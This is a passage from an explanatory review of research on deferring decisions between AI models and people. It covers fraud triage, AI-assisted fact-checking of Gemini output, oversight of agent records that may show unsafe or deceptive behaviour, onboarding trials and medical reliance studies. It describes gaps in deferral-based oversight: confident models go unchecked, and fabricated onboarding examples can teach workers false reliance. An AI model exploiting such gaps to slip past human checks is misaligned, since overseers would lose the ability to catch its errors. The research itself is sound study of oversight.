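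Mozannar and Sontag predicted the missing expert records, as they did with CIFAR-10H. But they had split those images at random, so the labelled half resembled the rest. Fraud analysts see the purchases that are difficult for an existing model, and their mistakes on those are poor evidence of how they would do on easy ones. Leitão and colleagues point out that the same problem returns after a deferral system goes into use. Humans don't answer the cases the system keeps, which makes it hard to retrain when fraudsters change their methods.

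They object that the usual rule ignores staff capacity because it chooses the best decision-maker for each case in isolation. If one analyst is better than the others at everything, the rule sends that analyst every deferred case. The deferral papers do allow limits on coverage. In the 2020 X-ray experiment, Mozannar and Sontag ranked the films by how strongly the system favoured deferral and set a cut-off to achieve any desired coverage. The 2023 integer program can cap the deferred share during training. Both methods control total human work, but neither divides it among analysts with different skills and limited hours.

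Leitão and colleagues also object to letting the classifier specialise. A specialised classifier provides no fallback when analysts are unavailable, and its predictions on deferred cases are useless to them as advice. The version of L_RS with cross-entropy mixed in should ease both problems.

### Deferral as oversight

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a simple form of deferral to checking AI output. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, was factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid judgements that agreed with the majority. If confidence was 62% or lower, people decided instead.

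The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. Dividing the sentences between the AI and the raters raised accuracy to 89.3%. The raters received 280 sentences, on which they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. When raters could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the result slightly.

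Deferral also left more than half of the AI's errors unchecked. Of the roughly 236 sentences the AI got wrong, about 111 went to people, and the other 125 or so stayed with the AI because it was confident. Even if people had judged all 280 deferred sentences perfectly, accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. The same weakness had appeared in the 2020 X-ray experiment, in a comparison system that deferred only when the classifier's confidence was low. Most films were negative for a given condition, so the classifier was very confident in its negative answers and the system never deferred them. The expert therefore had no chance to catch any disease the classifier had missed.

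In a later round, after more practice, individual human raters working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Seeing the AI's evidence no longer made them more accurate. A rejector trained on their earlier answers would have underestimated their accuracy.

Two studies from 2026 found less benefit on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined human answers with those of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on tasks that included detecting deception. The combination was 69.3% accurate, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence differed too little between its right and wrong answers to identify those items.

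The potential gain was larger in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), by Shi, Christ and colleagues, which covered 3,957 items, including records of AI agents that might be acting unsafely or deceptively. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect rejector would have reached 78.0%. The methods tested achieved almost none of this gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with AI models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the more accurate of the two alone.

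Both studies also tested ways for AI to assist the human raters, but neither trained a classifier and a rejector together, so it is unclear whether joint training, as in L_CE or L_RS, would do better on oversight tasks. Such training would need human answers on many examples of AI behaviour, and the rejector would still have to recognise when a confident model is wrong.

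## Experiments on teaching people when to rely on a model

Onboarding is meant to correct people's habits of relying on a model before they start working with it. Sontag's group first had people put the lessons into words themselves, and later used software to write the lessons for them.

### Choosing what to teach

In their teaching paper, Mozannar and colleagues based their choice of practice cases on a theory of how people learn from them. They assume that a person starts with a habit, such as using the AI whenever they doubt their own answer, and that each practice case creates an exception. If a new case closely resembles remembered ones, the person does what those cases taught, giving the closest ones more weight. Otherwise the person follows the habit. Each lesson has a radius, the distance within which the person treats a new case as similar. The theory draws on cognitive science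 research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences.

An algorithm can then search for the examples that would help this imagined learner most. It first records whether the person or the AI is the better judge of each case in a labelled dataset. It then tries each case with each possible radius as the next lesson, keeps the combination that removes the most errors, and repeats the search for the following lesson. In the version used with people, either the person or the AI must be the better judge of every case within the radius.

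Under that condition, this greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the error reduction possible with the best set of the same size. If the learner's habit causes 100 errors and the best nine lessons would leave 40, the nine chosen greedily leave at most about 62.

The guarantee applies to the imagined learner and assumes that the algorithm has a good deal of information about that learner. In one simulation with 30 lessons, the learner's final accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below that of a perfect rejector. Guessing the learner's prior habit widened the gap only to 6.9 points, but guessing where the learner made mistakes widened it to 13.5. With no lessons, the gap was 16.7 points. A hospital would therefore want records of its radiologists' errors before designing lessons for them.

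Each lesson has four steps. The person first answers a question or lets the AI answer it. They then see the correct answer, the AI's answer and which choice was better. Next, they see words typical of the region and two contrasting cases from either side of its edge, where opposite choices are better. Finally, they write down a rule about when to use the AI, which they can reread later.

### A trial with 150 crowdworkers

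The trial used questions about short Wikipedia passages. A leading question-answering model made too few systematic errors to teach people about, so Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. They recruited 150 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 50 to each of three groups.

One group took nine lessons chosen by the greedy algorithm. A second group took lessons chosen with LIME, an existing tool that highlights the words behind a model's prediction, and saw no contrasting cases. The third group had no lessons. Everyone then answered 15 test questions, seven of which the AI would get right. The scores below are F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. A perfect match scores 100.

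| | Greedy lessons | LIME lessons | No lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

The greedy lessons helped people recognise when to answer for themselves, but not when to use the AI. Their overall score was almost the same as the untaught group's, but the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Mozannar and colleagues hid the answer from the taught groups so they would have to rely on the lessons. They also suspect that some untaught workers pressed the AI button to save effort when the AI's answer matched their own, which would raise their score on those questions. The trial therefore can't show how much the lessons would add when the AI's answer is visible, as it would be in most workplaces. The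 AI alone scored 46.7, and nobody measured how people did without it.

Only 25 of the 50 people in the greedy group wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Those with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, against 53.5 for the rest. This comparison was not randomised, so people who wrote accurate rules may have been more careful readers.

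Even these participants scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. On each topic in the lessons, the AI was either always right or always wrong, so anyone who consistently followed accurate rules would have scored close to 100 on those questions. Mozannar and colleagues observe that people often did not follow their own rules.

### Letting software write the rules

Half of the taught group had not learned the intended lesson, so in their onboarding paper Mozannar and colleagues automated the rule-writing. Their method, IntegrAI, needs records of how people answer without the AI and when, before any training, they choose to use it. It converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. A region is a group of neighbouring embeddings with a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

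The method looks for regions where people's habits of reliance reduce accuracy. Suppose people ignore the AI on 100 similar images and get 70 right, while the AI gets 85 right. A rule to use the AI there would gain 15 correct answers. If people already used the AI on all 100, the same rule would gain nothing. The algorithm searches for the region with the largest gain, within limits on the region's size and on how many cases the recommendation may get wrong. It then updates the predicted habits and searches again. It temporarily replaces each region's sharp edge with a smooth one so that it can search using gradient descent.

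A language model describes each region from the captions of 15 cases inside it and five outside. The software then looks for the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model uses both to revise the description. In the paper's example, a region contains night-time images of highways without cars. The first description leaves out the absence of cars because captions mention only what is present. After the software finds an image outside the region, of a busy city street, that closely fits the description, the language model adds that the highway is uncongested.

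During onboarding, people practise the task and read a card that lists the average accuracy of people and of the AI, and the AI's accuracy on certain kinds of case. For each region, they judge an example with the AI's advice and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see the region's description, the recommendation and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

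### Traffic lights and quiz questions

In the main trial, crowdworkers looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with the help of an object detector, which gave its prediction, a confidence score and a box around any light it found. A second trial used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 provided answers with one-sentence explanations. Some participants also saw a recommendation beside each test case. All groups that worked with the AI, including those without onboarding, had read the card.

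| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points over the untrained team (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Trained people also used the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of images rather than 16.5%, and took about two seconds less per image. This suggests untrained people had been ignoring some good advice.

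The reported tests compare the team that received onboarding only with the untrained team, not with the person or the AI alone. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the trained team was 1.9 standard errors above the person alone and 2.4 above the AI alone. The lead over the person is just short of the usual threshold for significance, even before any correction.

It is also unclear which part of onboarding helped. A simpler version, which used another method's regions and offered only practice and feedback, reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues say this was not a significant improvement over the untrained team, and take it as a sign that familiarity with the task does not explain their result. But the two versions of onboarding differ by only about one standard error. Some of the descriptions also seem too vague to teach much, such as one that covers "various outdoor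 scenes during the daytime or nighttime" with several cars, traffic lights and signs. The practice and the galleries may have helped more than the descriptions did.

On the multiple-choice questions, onboarding had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons: the 20-point gap between people and the AI, and GPT-3.5's explanations, which sometimes included a statement that it could not answer and so already prompted people to think harder. Recommendations without onboarding seemed to lower accuracy by about five points and add six seconds per question, though with a corrected p-value of 0.10, the harm could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and current models answer far more of these questions correctly. If the size of the gap was the problem, onboarding crowdworkers for this task would probably help even less now.

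### What expertise protects against

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance, criticises the field for depending on crowdworkers and simulated AI. The teaching trial used both, and the onboarding trials used crowdworkers with real models. Professionals might know enough to judge the AI's advice for themselves.

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal, Sontag and colleagues tested 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them still in medical school. After practising with feedback, participants marked medical terms in patients' notes and matched each to one of more than 400,000 labels. Some got ten suggested labels for each term. For others, the researchers had deleted the correct label from the suggestions in a quarter of the less obvious cases. Anyone could search for a better label, so how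 often participants searched showed how much they trusted the list.

When the correct label was on the list, participants searched only 17% of the time. On terms that the software normally got wrong, they searched more than 80% of the time, so they had learned where it was weak. But when the researchers deleted a label that the software would normally find, participants searched 73% of the time and correctly labelled only 53% of the terms, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some settled for a near match, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. People who know a model's strengths can therefore rely on it too much when it fails somewhere new, which weakens the argument that a person in charge will catch unexpected errors.

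In a later stage, the software filled in whole annotations in advance. The same participants corrected wrong labels but were slower to reject badly chosen terms, and they added fewer annotations of their own. In exit surveys, they said they had been thorough. Levy and colleagues found no link between this loss of initiative and how good a participant had been at the task.

A much larger study compared people with different amounts of medical knowledge. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles with help from an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 images. The AI's help raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. When they saw only its prediction and confidence, their accuracy rose 8.6 points on images it got right and fell 14.6 points on those it got wrong. Explanations written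 by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, made people follow the AI more whether or not it was right, which increased the gain to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1.

The study also had 153 primary care physicians name skin diseases from photographs. Their accuracy rose from 11.5% to about 33% with AI, and wrong advice barely lowered it. This is limited evidence that they resisted wrong advice, because most of their unaided diagnoses were already wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues also caution that the two tasks are not directly comparable. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the physicians' task. A larger share of students than physicians were right only when the AI was right, which suggests that expertise helps.

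Members of the public who were right only when the AI was right were less accurate before seeing its advice (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others), so the people with the most to gain from help were also the easiest to mislead. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its lead author, Orson Xu, is quoted in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner."

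Professionals are not immune, however: wrong predictions also misled the clinicians in the respiratory failure study.

### Too much reliance and too little

There is broad, though no longer recent, evidence for the onboarding paper's conjecture that a person with AI advice is no more accurate than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

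The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%, so the conjecture does not always hold. On fake hotel reviews, where the AI also scored 73%, people scored 55% alone and 69% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, onboarding has to teach that judgement to people who perform worse than the AI, and there are more of them as models improve.

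Newer results are mixed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026) studied the review of court rulings against defendants who fail to respond. The AI outperformed unassisted reviewers on every requirement they checked, but reviewers who had its help generally did better than either. They caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. By contrast, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI for items where it had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right but had no significant effect where it was wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

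Reducing over-reliance can cause under-reliance. Jain and colleagues cite studies in which explanations that gave arguments for and against an answer made people reject more wrong advice, but also more right advice. *AI, Take the Wheel*, a May 2026 paper, cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. The traffic-light trial fits that finding, since onboarding improved accuracy while making people use the AI more. A general warning to be sceptical would probably have made those participants less accurate.

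### Teaching a false lesson

The same lessons could lead people to rely on an unreliable model. In the teaching paper, Mozannar and colleagues warn that someone could fabricate the AI's predictions during onboarding to manipulate workers into relying on it when the stakes are high. Whoever chose the false predictions could teach workers any pattern of reliance.

Mozannar and colleagues believe that lessons based on unaltered data can give an unbiased picture of the AI, but that also depends on who picks the examples. Nine real cases from topics on which the AI excels could mislead a worker as badly as nine invented ones. The teaching paper assumes that workers stop getting feedback on each answer once the real work begins, so a misled worker might not find out for a long time.
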